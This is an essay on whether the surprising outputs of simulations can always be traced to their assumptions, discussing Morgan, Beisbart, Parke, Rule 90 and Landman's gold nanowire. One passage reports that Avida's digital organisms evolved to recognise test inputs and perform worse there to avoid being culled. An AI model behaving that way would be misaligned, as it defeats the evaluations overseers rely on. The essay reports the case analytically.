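# Whether the surprising outputs of computational models can always be traced to their built-in assumptions

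## The claim and what "traced" can mean

A computational model describes a real or imaginary system precisely enough for a computer to work out the consequences of the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) dates the first scientific uses of such models to meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. Researchers now model galaxies, epidemics, climates and economies, and the results often surprise even the people who wrote the models. Some philosophers hold that these surprises are always of a limited kind, because whatever comes out of a model follows from what somebody put into it, so a patient enough investigator could always trace a strange result back to the assumptions behind it. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, gave this view its best-known wording in 2005. She had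 in mind models that people write themselves. It is less clear whether her claim holds for neural networks, whose builders write very little of what the finished model contains.

### Morgan's sentence and its setting

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, compared mathematical models with laboratory experiments in economics. Economists change something in a model and see what follows, whereas in an experiment they watch people trade, bargain or cooperate. She granted that economists build both from pieces of theory, data and established recipes, and that both can outlive their original purpose. But a model is an artificial world made of mathematics, while an experiment contains a piece of the real economic world, namely people making decisions. She therefore concluded that models can surprise economists, but experiments can also "confound" them by producing results that are "both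 surprising and unexplainable within the given realm of theory".

Morgan's main example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. He gave participants cards with reservation prices (the most a buyer may pay, the least a seller may accept) taken from a supply and demand model, and let buyers and sellers bargain in pairs. The average price was lower and sales were higher than the model predicted for equilibrium, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. Morgan pointed out that if his rules had forced the participants to behave as the model described, they would have converged on the equilibrium and he would have learned nothing about it.

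On her account, the modeller is in a different position, because the economist knows what went into the model. The point of using the model is that it may reveal unexpected aspects of its behaviour. In principle, though, the economist who built it has set the constraints on its behaviour, "however opaque they may be", so its outcomes, however unexpected, can be "traced back to, and re-explained in terms of, the model". Her examples of the assumptions that limit a model are starting values, parameter values and *ceteris paribus* assumptions, which hold other things equal.

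The exact wording of Morgan's sentence matters, and later authors have not always kept it. French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, replace "re-explained" with "re-examined" and "economist" with "scientist", and omit "But in principle". Anyone can re-examine a result, even one that nobody will ever understand, but re-explaining it requires understanding it. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, quotes the sentence accurately, and Varenne's (2015) French translation, in *La surprise comme mesure de l'empiricité des simulations computationnelles*, keeps "re-explained" as "réexpliquées".

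The change from "economist" to "scientist" reflects the claim's spread beyond economics. Morgan was writing about mathematical models in economics and mentioned simulation only in passing. French and Murphy credit Marcel Boumans, Parke, Adrian Currie and Claus Beisbart with extending the discussion to computer simulations across the sciences. In a footnote, they suggest that the claim should perhaps have been limited to economics, where the complexity of human behaviour might explain the contrast, but they follow the others in generalising. Parke thinks the claim needed little extension, since she takes Morgan's "mathematical model experiment" to mean a simulation already. Varenne criticises Morgan for drawing no significant distinction between mathematical models and simulations. Parke rejects the ranking of experiments over simulations that the claim is supposed to support, as does Currie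 in *The argument from surprise* (2018).

### What a simulation consists of

Here, a simulation means running a model on a computer, step by step. Parke describes the ingredients as a model in some initial state and a set of transition rules that specify how it updates. The state is the list of values that describe the system at one moment. For a storm, these might be the pressure, temperature and wind at every point of a grid. Starting from the initial state, the computer applies the transition rules repeatedly to turn each state into the next. Most models also have parameters, numbers that stay the same throughout a run but that the modeller could have set differently.

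Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (1971) has all of these parts. Its agents are squares of two colours on a chessboard, and each has a preference about how many of its neighbours share its colour. The strength of that preference is a parameter. Schelling found that with both mild and strong preferences, the board separated into blocks of one colour after several rounds, although no agent follows a rule about blocks.

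The code is also more than a copy of the rules. Many scientific models start from equations in which time and space are continuous, and a programmer has to divide both into finite pieces before a computer can use them. The computer therefore only approximates a solution to the original equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds that the algorithm, programming language, compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) and computer can each change the results. Strictly speaking, then, a simulation is a specific program running on a specific machine.

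Rule 90 is a simulation small enough to run on paper. It is a cellular automaton, a model in which a grid of cells updates in steps according to the values of nearby cells. The grid is a single row, endless in both directions, and each cell holds a 1 (live) or a 0 (dead). All cells update at once. Whatever its current value, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise it becomes 0.

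The name comes from writing the rule out in full. A cell and its two neighbours can show eight patterns, from 111 down to 000, and for these the new value of the middle cell is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. As Physlets, a collection of teaching simulations, explains, those eight digits are the number 90 in binary. A table of eight answers allows 256 different rules, so the number 90 serves as the model's one parameter. The starting state is a single live cell at position 0. The first steps look like this:

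| Step | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Live cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Up to step 3 the pattern seems to be spreading and filling in. At step 4 everything vanishes except two cells at the outer edges, eight places apart. This is a modest surprise, but it is enough to show how many different things "traced" can mean.

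### From a fixed output to a reason for it

In its weakest sense, "traced" means determination, where the program, inputs and machine completely fix the output. Rule 90 started from a single live cell, for example, always produces two live cells at step 4. Simulations that use random numbers usually fit this description too, if the inputs include the seed, the number from which the program generates its random-looking sequence. Determination is a fact about the process and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Parke makes this point against those who think a modeller cannot really be surprised. A person may know everything about a model's initial conditions and transition rules and still not know its future states, which is why people run simulations.

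A step-by-step trace is a complete record of the operations that led to an output. For the last line of the table, the record starts with the cells at 4 and −4, which become live because each has exactly one live neighbour, at 3 and −3 respectively. The cells at −2, 0 and 2 each have two live neighbours, so they stay dead. The cells at −3, −1, 1 and 3 were live in the previous line but have only dead neighbours, so they die. Doing the same for the three earlier steps would complete the trace back to the single live cell at step 0.

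A program can be deterministic without keeping such a record. If it overwrites each row with the next, only the last row remains. Somebody who still has the program, the inputs and a suitable machine can run it again and record each row, but the history can't be recovered from the last row and the rule alone. The rule gives each row only one successor, but on an endless row, four different rows lead to the one at step 4. They are the real step 3 and the three rows made by flipping all of its cells, only the even-numbered ones or only the odd-numbered ones. Each of these flips changes either both neighbours of a given cell or neither, so it doesn't affect whether exactly one of them is live.

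Suppose the record is complete. It still describes only the run that took place, while the person hunting down a surprise normally wants to know which assumption was responsible. Attribution means finding the assumptions whose change would have changed the output, and how much each contributed, and for that one needs runs that did not take place. With Rule 90 they are easy to do:

- Let a cell become live if *at least* one neighbour is live. Step 4 then has five live cells, and the collapse is gone.
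- Keep the arithmetic but count the cell itself along with its two neighbours, so that it becomes live if an odd number of the three are live. Wolfram shows this variant, rule 150, beside Rule 90. It has five live cells at step 3 and three at step 4, so there is still a collapse.
- Start with two live cells, at positions 0 and 2. Now step 3 has two live cells and step 4 has four, and the drop has become a rise.
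- Bend the row into a ring of eight cells, as a programmer might do because no computer holds an endless row. Positions −4 and 4 are then the same cell, both its neighbours are live at step 3, and at step 4 the whole ring is dead for good.
- Change the answers for 111, 110 and 011. Nothing happens, because from a single live cell no two adjacent cells are ever live together.

The trace contains only the fact behind the last item, since it records which lines of the table the run consulted. For each of the others, the investigator had to choose something to alter and run a new calculation. These calculations show that the drop depends on the words "exactly one", on the starting state and on the length of the row. It is harder to divide the credit among these, because changing any one of them is enough to remove the result.

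Even a full list of such findings from altered runs can leave a person puzzled by the two isolated cells. They may still not know why the collapse comes at step 4 rather than step 5, or whether it will happen again. They lack an explanation, which is an account that a person can understand and that shows why the output was to be expected.

Rule 90 has a very good one. Pascal's triangle starts with a single 1, and every number below it is the sum of the two nearest numbers in the row above, with blanks counting as 0. A sum of two whole numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd. With odd as live and even as dead, this is Rule 90's update rule. Both patterns start with a single 1 and grow by the same rule, so row *t* of the automaton is row *t* of Pascal's triangle with the odd entries live. The entries sit two places apart, from position −*t* to position *t*. Row 3 is 1, 3, 3, 1, all odd,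 which gives four live cells. Row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where only the two ends are odd, so the live cells are at −4 and 4.

This makes step 4 look less strange, and a little algebra shows when it will happen again. Row *t* of Pascal's triangle lists the coefficients of (1 + *x*)^*t*. Squaring 1 + *x* gives 1 + 2*x* + *x*², and discarding terms with even coefficients leaves 1 + *x*². Squaring that and discarding again leaves 1 + *x*⁴. Each further squaring doubles the exponent and leaves only the two end terms, so the row shrinks to two live cells at every step that is a power of two. The row just before each of these is always full. Every adjacent pair in row 3, for example, adds up to an even number, so the two entries are both odd or both even. Since the row begins with a 1, every entry must be odd. The same argument works for row 7, row 15 and so on.

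The equivalence with Pascal's triangle is exact, as Wolfram Science's *Pascal's triangle and rule 90* states. The same note gives a formula for the number of live cells at step *t*, which is 2 raised to the number of 1s in *t* written in binary. Step 3 (11 in binary) has four live cells, and step 4 (100) has two. For step 1,023 the formula gives 1,024 live cells, and for step 1,024 only two, which are 2,048 places apart. Tracing that last result would involve more than a million cell updates, and someone who checked them all would be certain of the result but still not know why it was so.

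This explanation depends on mathematics that the program does not mention and that its author need not have known. Wolfram reports that Édouard Lucas in 1877 and James Glaisher in 1899 had each worked out how to find the remainders of the entries in Pascal's triangle from their digits, but that the nested pattern of the odd entries had apparently escaped wide notice until he drew attention to it in 1982. Someone who did not know that arithmetic could have determination, the complete trace and the complete list of altered runs, and still have no reason for the collapse. Nobody has found a comparable explanation for the pattern that Rule 30, another of the 256 rules, produces from the same single cell.

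### What the sentence asserts

Morgan clearly asserts both determination and explanation in her sentence. The builder has set the constraints, and elsewhere in the article she compares models to a laboratory experiment so tightly designed that its rules completely determine the results. For explanation, she uses the word "re-explained". It is less clear what she means by tracing an outcome back to the model, which could mean retracing the steps or finding what was responsible. But she refers to "the model" as a whole, and an economist who derives a strange result from the equations has traced it back that far without singling out any assumption. Morgan may therefore be suggesting attribution in the sense of the altered runs above, but she does not state it.

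Morgan moves from determination to explanation with the words "so that", as if assumptions that determine a result must also explain it. Varenne objects that her argument treats whatever follows from the rules as something obvious that people have merely not noticed yet, and he cites the logician Gilles Dowek for the reply that analytic does not mean evident. Morgan's step is reasonable enough for a small model that an economist solves with pencil and paper, because working out the result tends to show why it holds. In a long simulation, the run itself may be the only derivation available. The rules then determine the result, but the derivation doesn't explain it, as happens when someone reaches step 1,024 of Rule 90 by brute calculation.

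The strength of the claim then depends on what "in principle" means. If it allows for an investigator with unlimited time and memory, for whom a million updates count as an explanation, the claim means little more than that the model determined its output, which hardly anybody would deny. If it means that a human economist could grasp some account of the result, the claim is much stronger, and the fact that Rule 90 has such an account is no evidence that other models do. French and Murphy, setting out Morgan's position, write that a simulation's design and implementation can fully explain its result, and attribute any surprise to the scientist's cognitive limitations. That leaves open whether an explanation would count if only an unlimited mind could follow it.

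The phrase "in terms of the model" is also unclear, though less seriously. Read strictly, it rules out the best explanation of Rule 90's behaviour, which uses Pascal's triangle, because the triangle's numbers appear nowhere in the program. Morgan presumably meant more loosely that one can derive the result from the model's assumptions with whatever mathematics helps. Pascal's triangle qualifies on that reading, but the model's builder is then no better placed than anyone else to find the explanation.

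## Why simulations are said to surprise but never confound

Morgan needed the claim about tracing for a larger conclusion, that experiments can teach economists something models cannot. A confounding result gives economists a new phenomenon to explain, and she thought that only an experiment could produce one. Step by step, her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Whoever builds a model fixes the constraints on its behaviour.
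2. The model's output follows from those constraints and from nothing else.
3. Once people know the constraints, they can explain whatever follows from them.
4. A result that people can explain in this way cannot confound their theory.

The numbering is not Morgan's, and she only implies the last two steps. Her argument needs both, because an output may come entirely from the builder's constraints and still make no sense to anyone, or it may make sense and still undermine a theory.

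### What an experiment leaves open

Morgan holds that this argument doesn't apply to experiments, because the experimenter's rules leave part of the result open. In Chamberlin's classroom market, a buyer and a seller could agree on any price between the limits on their cards, or fail to agree. The low prices and high sales came from how people bargained within those rules, so Chamberlin could not explain them by going back to the supply and demand model he had used to set the limits.

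Morgan accepts that some experiments leave too little open. An experimenter may borrow so many restrictions from a model that the participants can only do what the model requires. She calls their behaviour "over-tamed". The design then completely determines the result, and the experimenter, like someone working with a mathematical model, may be "surprised, but not actually confounded". Using real people is therefore not enough to make confounding possible. Morgan needs a distinction between set-ups that leave the result open and set-ups that determine it, along with the claim that every model determines its results.

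Confoundment also takes time. When an odd pattern first appears, experimenters suspect their own design and repeat the experiment with new participants and small changes to see if the pattern goes away. Some patterns persist, such as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Economists eventually stop trying to remove such a pattern and try to explain it. Morgan writes that patterns like these "at first confound the profession", which suggests that the confoundment need not be permanent. She doesn't say whether "unexplainable" means that the theory could never explain the result or only that nobody has explained it yet.

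### Lovelace, Wittgenstein and simulations as arguments

The idea that a computer can only give back what people put in goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She wanted to discourage exaggerated hopes for the machine, but she still expected people to learn from it, because putting mathematics into a form the engine could handle would show parts of the subject in a new light.

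In a passage that French and Murphy quote, Ludwig Wittgenstein makes a related point about proofs. He allows that an experiment's result may properly surprise people, but says that surprise at the end of a chain of inference is only a sign that "unclarity or some misunderstanding still reigns". If a simulation is a chain of inference, its surprises should disappear once somebody understands the chain.

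Claus Beisbart and John Norton argued in 2012 that simulations are inferences, including Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers. According to French and Murphy's account of this view, researchers build what they already know into the assumptions, and the computer transforms this knowledge by a logical process. Beisbart and Norton accept that the results are new in that nobody knew them before, but they say that researchers infer these results, whereas experimenters discover theirs. The inference need not be strictly deductive, so the assumptions may make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

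Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, extended Morgan's argument to simulations in general and made it more exact. He borrowed Kant's comparison of the experimenter to a judge questioning a witness. The witness's answer is worthless if the way the judge asks the question already determines it. Beisbart calls this over-control. A study is over-controlled if the assumptions needed to set it up and understand it logically imply its result.

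If the laws of nature are deterministic, every experiment has only one possible outcome, but this doesn't make it over-controlled, because the experimenter's assumptions may still not imply that outcome. Knowing the relevant laws doesn't make it over-controlled either. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how a fluid flows under unusual conditions. She knows that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, describe it completely, but she can't solve them, so she pours the fluid and watches. The equations aren't among the assumptions needed to run the experiment, because somebody who had never heard of them could have done it too. They would be among the assumptions of a simulation of the same fluid, because the simulation couldn't run without them.

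Beisbart's main example is the Michelson–Morley experiment of the 1880s, which looked for the earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. Physicists needed many assumptions to interpret the experiment, but none of these implied its result. A programmer who wanted to replace the experiment with a simulation would have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the earth moves relative to the ether or that it does not, and the output would follow from that choice. This is the best case for Morgan's position, because it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated the actual result from the ether theory it overturned.

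### What builders fix and what they know

Most of Morgan's critics accept that a model's output follows from what went into it, though the claim depends on what counts as going in. Beisbart adds the condition that the hardware works as intended, and the philosopher Wendy Parker takes hardware failures seriously enough to regard simulations as experiments on the computer itself. Beisbart replies that a computer is an instrument. Looking up a file is not an experiment, even if a faulty disk returns it damaged. If the hardware is counted among the things that determine the output, a hardware fault is no exception to the claim. Measurements are no exception either. A cosmologist may use observations of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, to choose the starting state of a simulated universe. Nature influences this simulation only before it starts,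 and the measurements are fixed inputs from then on.

The claim that the builder fixes the constraints has caused more disagreement, because fixing something is easily confused with knowing it. Francesco Guala, another philosopher of economics, argued in 2002 that experimenters can use part of a system as a black box, relying on it without understanding how it works. According to Jebeile (2017), in *Computer Simulation, Experiment, and Novelty*, Guala thought simulations were different because a modeller can in principle know everything in the program.

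Parke lists several reasons why a modeller may not fully understand the model she uses. Someone else may have written it, or a large team may have, as often happens in climate science, so that no one person understands all of it. A modeller who works in a high-level programming language may not know how it carries out her instructions. She may also set up a starting state with features she didn't intend. Boumans, who described mathematics as a "quasi-matter" from which people build models, likewise argued that builders are often ignorant of their own models.

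These are good reasons to doubt that builders know their models, but they do not show that anybody else set the constraints. A programmer who overlooks an assumption hidden in the code has still put it there, and Morgan allowed for this with the words "however opaque they may be". Her first premise therefore holds if "fixes" means only that the constraints come from the people who made the model, whether or not they noticed. But then she can't assume, in the next stage of her argument, that the builder can list the constraints when a surprising result needs explaining.

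Parke proposes paying less attention to how researchers react and more to what surprised them. If confoundment were only a state of mind, she argues, the same study could count as an experiment for one group of researchers and a simulation for another. She distinguishes unexpected behaviour, which appears while a system is running, from hidden mechanisms, which were in the system all along without the researcher knowing. Physicists saw unexpected behaviour in 2007, when they were trying to make a heavy form of magnesium and also found aluminium-42, which nobody had thought could exist. Barbara McClintock found a hidden mechanism when she traced the mottled patterns of maize to genes that move from one place on a chromosome to another.

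Parke's example of unexpected behaviour in a simulation comes from Avida, a program in which pieces of self-copying code, called digital organisms, mutate and compete for computing resources. Charles Ofria and colleagues wanted a population that could not adapt, so that they could study harmful and neutral mutations alone. Whenever a mutation appeared, they measured the fitness of a copy of the mutant in a separate test environment and killed the mutant if the mutation was beneficial. The population kept adapting anyway. The researchers found that the organisms had evolved to detect the inputs used in the test environment and to perform worse in response. Mutants that were fitter in the main population therefore did not look beneficial in the test, and they survived. The researchers called this evolved "predator avoidance", though Parke leaves open whether that is the right description.

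The case supports Morgan more than it counts against her. Ofria and colleagues traced the surprise to the recognisable test inputs in their own set-up, and the result did not contradict the theory of evolution. If researchers kill every organism that does well in a test, selection will favour organisms that do badly in the test and well elsewhere. But the case also shows that "the builder sets the constraints" may be a weak claim. The researchers wrote the rules of copying, mutation and testing, but nobody wrote the code that lowered performance in the test. That code evolved, and the researchers had to examine it before they could explain the surprise.

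Hidden mechanisms are harder to find in a simulation. Parke's example is Sugarscape, a model by Joshua Epstein in which agents live on a grid whose cells hold different amounts of sugar. At each step, an agent moves to the nearest cell with the most sugar in its neighbourhood and uses some sugar up. Rules like these produce migrations, unequal distributions of wealth and a limit on how many agents the grid can support. Some readers found these patterns too familiar to be surprising. Epstein replied that they should be surprised that such simple local rules are enough to produce the patterns. Parke counts the rules' ability to do this as a hidden mechanism, since it was there before anyone ran the model.

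Epstein's discovery is weaker than McClintock's. She found a process inside maize that no biologist knew of, whereas Sugarscape's agents have no undiscovered parts. He found a fact about what his rules imply. Parke partly concedes this, since she places the hidden mechanism at the level of the whole population and says that physical systems are arguably much better for finding mechanisms at lower levels. Still, such a fact can prove someone wrong. Anyone who believed that wealth could become unequal only under complicated social rules would have to give that up after seeing Sugarscape, without any new observation of a real society.

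### Consequences that nobody has worked out

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replied to the objection that a machine can never surprise people by saying that machines often surprised him. He thought the objection came from a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, the assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He added that people who assume this naturally conclude that merely working out consequences has no value.

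Turing's account of his own surprises is less damaging to Morgan's view than this reply suggests. He said they came from doing his calculations hurriedly and taking risks. He might assume, for example, that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, then forget he had assumed it by the time he saw the result. Surprises of this sort are very easy to trace, because he only had to remember the assumption to explain the result.

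Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, went further in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He accepted that a simulation is no better than its assumptions and that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, but he argued that people could still learn new things from simulations in two ways. The obvious way is that people may have correct premises and be unable to see what they imply. All correct reasoning may be a system of tautologies, he wrote, but "only God can make direct use of that fact". People who know how gases behave, for example, still need calculations to forecast the weather.

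Simon's other way concerns systems whose basic laws are poorly known. Researchers usually want to explain only a few features of a system, and these may depend on how its parts are organised and hardly at all on what each part is like inside. A simulation that gets the organisation right may reproduce those features even if its builder knows little about the parts. Sugarscape is an attempt at this kind of simplification. Its agents are nothing like people in detail, but the distribution of wealth they produce may not depend on those details.

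Turing and Simon show that a result can be new to the people whose assumptions produced it. Wittgenstein could agree, since he held that a surprised person has not yet understood the proof. Morgan also says that models surprise people, but her argument depends on the premise that the result will make sense to people once they know the constraints and have followed the inference. The earlier example of Rule 90 gives a reason to doubt this premise, because a person could check every cell up to step 1,024 without learning why the pattern collapses there. According to Jebeile, the sociologist Deborah Dowling observed in 1999 that simulations often rest on calculations too fast for a scientist to follow and on equations with no exact solution. Scientists therefore treat a simulation much as they would a piece of laboratory equipment, trying things out to see what happens.

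One defense of the premise is that a derivation surprises people only because it is too long to keep in mind. French and Murphy test this against Einstein's 1905 derivation of *E* = *mc*², which is only three pages long.

Einstein's argument starts with a body at rest that sends out two equal pulses of light in opposite directions, with total energy *L*. The pulses balance, so the body stays at rest. According to relativity, the same light has a slightly larger energy for an observer moving past at speed *v*, *L*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. Energy is conserved both for this observer and for one at rest, so the body must have lost more energy according to the moving observer. Einstein treated the difference, which is about ½(*L*/*c*²)*v*² at low speeds, as a loss of kinetic energy. Kinetic energy at low speeds is ½*mv*², and the body's speed relative to the moving observer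 has not changed, so its mass must have fallen by *L*/*c*².

Einstein's derivation is easier to survey than most others of comparable importance, but physicists found the result astonishing. Lise Meitner, who later helped to explain nuclear fission, heard him present it in Salzburg in 1909 and recalled it more than fifty years later as "overwhelmingly new and surprising". French and Murphy point out that physicists already knew of some relation between mass and energy for electromagnetic radiation, and Friedrich Hasenöhrl had even derived a formula that differed from Einstein's only by a numerical factor. They suggest that physicists were surprised to see such a relation derived from general principles about space and time.

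The example counts against the idea that surprise comes only from long calculations. It less clearly refutes Wittgenstein, because Meitner also said that she had not realised the full implications of relativity at the time, and he could reply that she was surprised because she had not yet understood. French and Murphy also mention in a footnote that Einstein's derivation was flawed, so following each step would not have been a perfect route to understanding anyway. The case does show that a person can follow an inference from start to finish and still have most of the work of understanding ahead. Morgan's third premise does not distinguish following an inference from seeing why its conclusion was to be expected. The premise holds for Turing's voltages and for Avida, but not for derivations in general.

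### Which theory a result confounds

By Morgan's definition, a confounding result is unexplainable "within the given realm of theory", and French and Murphy argue that a lot depends on which realm that is. If it is special relativity, Einstein's result cannot confound anybody, because he derived it from special relativity. If it is the physics of electromagnetism as most physicists understood it in 1905, the result was both surprising and unexplainable, so derivation alone confounded physicists without any new observation.

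They find the same ambiguity in Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who held that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one. The light ball should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should also fall faster. If the given theory is Aristotle's, it cannot explain the conclusion that it is false, but it can if it includes all the steps of Galileo's argument. An Aristotelian could escape the contradiction by, for example, denying that a light body must slow a heavier one it is tied to. But even without an experiment, the argument forced anyone who held the theory to choose between giving it up and finding such an escape.

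Simulations can force such choices too. Beisbart begins his paper with a cosmologist whose simulated universe does not match what she knows of the real one. She concludes that one of her assumptions about the early universe was wrong, changes it and runs the program again. The first run was over-controlled in Beisbart's sense, since its output followed from its assumptions. It still gave her a reason to reject one of them, because she could compare the output with existing astronomical observations. She could not have made this comparison without running the simulation, because she did not already know what her assumption implied.

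A simulation can also explain an observation that at first seems confounding. Jebeile describes VirgoHI21, a cloud of gas that astronomers first took for a "dark" galaxy, with as much mass as the Milky Way but no stars. According to cosmological theory, a galaxy of that mass should have stars. Pierre-Alain Duc and colleagues noticed that the cloud forms a long trail behind a spiral galaxy, and they simulated a second galaxy passing close by at around 1,000 kilometres per second. In the simulation, the encounter pulled out gas, which gathered into an isolated, rotating cloud like the observed one. They concluded that VirgoHI21 is debris from a near-collision some 750 million years ago, not a galaxy. If they were right, the theory could have explained the observation all along, and astronomers were confounded only because nobody had worked out enough of its consequences.

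The example again raises the question of what Morgan meant by "unexplainable". If she meant only that nobody has yet explained the result, simulations can confound too, since their results often go unexplained for a while. If she meant that the theory could never explain it, experimenters may be unable to tell whether a strange result has confounded them, because some results that seem to contradict the theory will turn out, like VirgoHI21, to follow from it.

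Currie tried to explain the value of surprise without making it purely a matter of psychology. On his account, a study can be productively surprising if its results can conflict with what researchers have reason to expect and if those expectations concern a wide range of subjects. A result that only upsets a guess about one model therefore has little value. He says productive surprises can come from contact between theory and new observations, which is usually associated with experiments, or from spelling out and combining different parts of what people already know, which is usually associated with simulations. Researchers may have good reasons to believe each part without ever having checked what the parts imply together.

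His example is a simulation of how sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, walked. According to French and Murphy, the result was unexpected and led the investigators to reconsider their explanation of how the animals moved. Sauropods are extinct, so no experiment on living animals could have produced the surprise instead. French and Murphy say that Currie offers the case as a simulation that confounds in Morgan's own sense. It at least made researchers rethink their theory, which is most of what Morgan wanted from confoundment.

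Currie's two sources also suggest the most defensible version of Morgan's position, which would drop the claim that simulations leave theory undisturbed but keep the claim that they bring no new observations. French and Murphy accept this difference, which is hard to deny. Morgan's fourth premise is stronger, and it is false as it stands. A result that follows from one set of assumptions can be a serious problem for people who believed something else, and even for people who accepted the assumptions without knowing what they implied. The premise is true only of the assumptions that produced the result. If they are consistent and the program implements them correctly, its output cannot contradict them.

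### The gold nanowire

In each of these cases, the surprise came from a derivation or an observation, and in one case from both. In 1990 the physicist Uzi Landman and his co-workers published a large molecular dynamics simulation, which calculates the movements of individual atoms from the forces between them. When they brought a simulated nickel tip close to a simulated sheet of gold, they were amazed to see gold atoms jump to the tip. When they pressed the tip into the gold and slowly pulled it back, a wire of gold atoms about a nanometre thick stretched behind it. "Gold is not supposed to do this", Landman told an interviewer. Some years later, researchers confirmed the wire in real gold by atomic force microscopy, which examines a surface with an extremely fine tip.

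Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, uses the case to ask what kind of understanding simulations provide. The physical laws in Landman's program were well known and helped to produce the wire, but so did the work of building a model, writing it in code and adapting it to a particular machine. Lenhard concludes that the simulation did not explain the wire in the usual sense. Someone who knew the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and had watched the whole simulation would still not see how the equation led to the wire. He contrasts this with a standard that Richard Feynman took from Paul Dirac, that a physicist understands an equation if she can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it, which nobody could do for the gold.

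Landman could change the simulation and see what difference it made. Lenhard describes another of his studies, in which two surfaces slide past each other with a thin film of lubricant between them. When the gap was only nanometres wide, the lubricant molecules formed layers and behaved more like a soft solid than a liquid, which increased the friction. Landman's group then made the gap oscillate slightly, which broke up the layers and reduced the friction. An engineer could use this to control the friction, even though nobody could derive it from the theory by hand. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding and admits that some people would not call it understanding at all. It is close to attribution, since the altered runs show which conditions make a difference, but it can stop well short of explanation.

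The nanowire is difficult for Morgan because the simulation and the experiment showed the same thing. If physicists had seen the real wire before anyone simulated it, it would have contradicted everything they expected of gold and no one could have explained it, so the experiment would have confounded them. The simulated wire contradicted the same expectations. To treat it differently, Morgan would have to say that the known laws of atomic physics explain it, but those laws apply to real gold too. If deriving the wire from them on a computer counts as explaining it, then existing theory could also have explained the real wire, which therefore did not confound anyone. If the derivation doesn't count, because nobody could follow it or learn from it why the wire forms, then the simulated wire was both surprising and unexplained. Choosing a different theory as the given one doesn't separate the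 two results either, since both confound when measured against what physicists believed about ordinary pieces of gold and neither does when measured against the laws of atomic physics.

Still, only the microscope could have shown that no wire forms when a real nickel tip leaves real gold, and so that something in Landman's program was wrong. Running the program again could not have exposed the error, since the same assumptions would have produced the same wire. Until the experimental results arrived, physicists had to consider that the wire might be an artefact of some choice in the model or the code that its builders had thought harmless.

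## What counts as a built-in assumption

If Landman's gold wire was an artefact, its cause could have been in many places. Morgan's examples of what limits a model, such as starting values and parameter values, are things an economist writes down deliberately. A running program also depends on choices its programmer made without much thought, and on choices the designers of the compiler or processor made years earlier.

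### From the theory down to the processor

In a weather model, people fix something at each of these layers:

| Layer | Example from a weather model |
|---|---|
| Theory | Air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations |
| Simplification | A formula stands in for clouds too small for the grid |
| Parameter values | How quickly cloud droplets turn into rain |
| Numerical method | The size of the grid cells and the length of a time step |
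| Code | The order in which the program updates the cells, and any mistakes |
| Compiler | The machine instructions that carry out each line |
| Hardware | How many digits the processor keeps for each number |

The upper layers of a weather model contain claims about the weather, while the lower layers contain choices about how to compute the forecast. Meteorologists hope that these choices make little difference to the result.

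Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, divide building an agent-based model into four roles, though one person may play them all. A "thematician" describes the system, usually in ordinary language. A modeller turns the description into formal rules, and normally has to pick one of many sets of rules that would fit it. A computer scientist replaces anything a computer can't handle with an approximation, and a programmer writes the code. Scientific papers usually describe the modeller's version, but the results come from the computer scientist's, so a reader who traces a surprising result to the published model may overlook an approximation that produced it.

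Even the length of a run can decide the result. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published an influential simulation of how social norms develop. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt it in *Appearances can be deceiving* and got the opposite results just by running it for longer. They also reversed the results by slightly changing some parameters or by replacing some of the model's arbitrary assumptions.

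### Errors and artefacts

Galán and colleagues define an error as a mismatch between what the developer thinks the model is and what it is. A developer who means to loop through all the agents but reaches only some of them has made an error. Nobody can find errors by reading the code alone, because they depend on what the developer intended. Even a program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 contains no error if the developer wanted it to do that.

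Galán and colleagues call an assumption core if the developer believes it is important for the model's purpose, and accessory if the developer includes it only to make the model complete. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the developer wrongly considered irrelevant. It can appear even in a program that does exactly what its author intended. For example, a modeller might put agents on a grid of squares only because the model needs to give them locations. If the significant result disappears on a grid of hexagons, it was an artefact of the squares. By this definition, the result stops being an artefact once somebody discovers its cause.

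A step-by-step trace reveals neither kind of problem by itself, because it shows what each rule did but not which rules the builder meant to write or which ones she thought mattered. Axelrod, whom Galán and colleagues quote, found that checking a program often took much more work than writing it, because an unexpected result might be either a mistake or a real consequence of the model.

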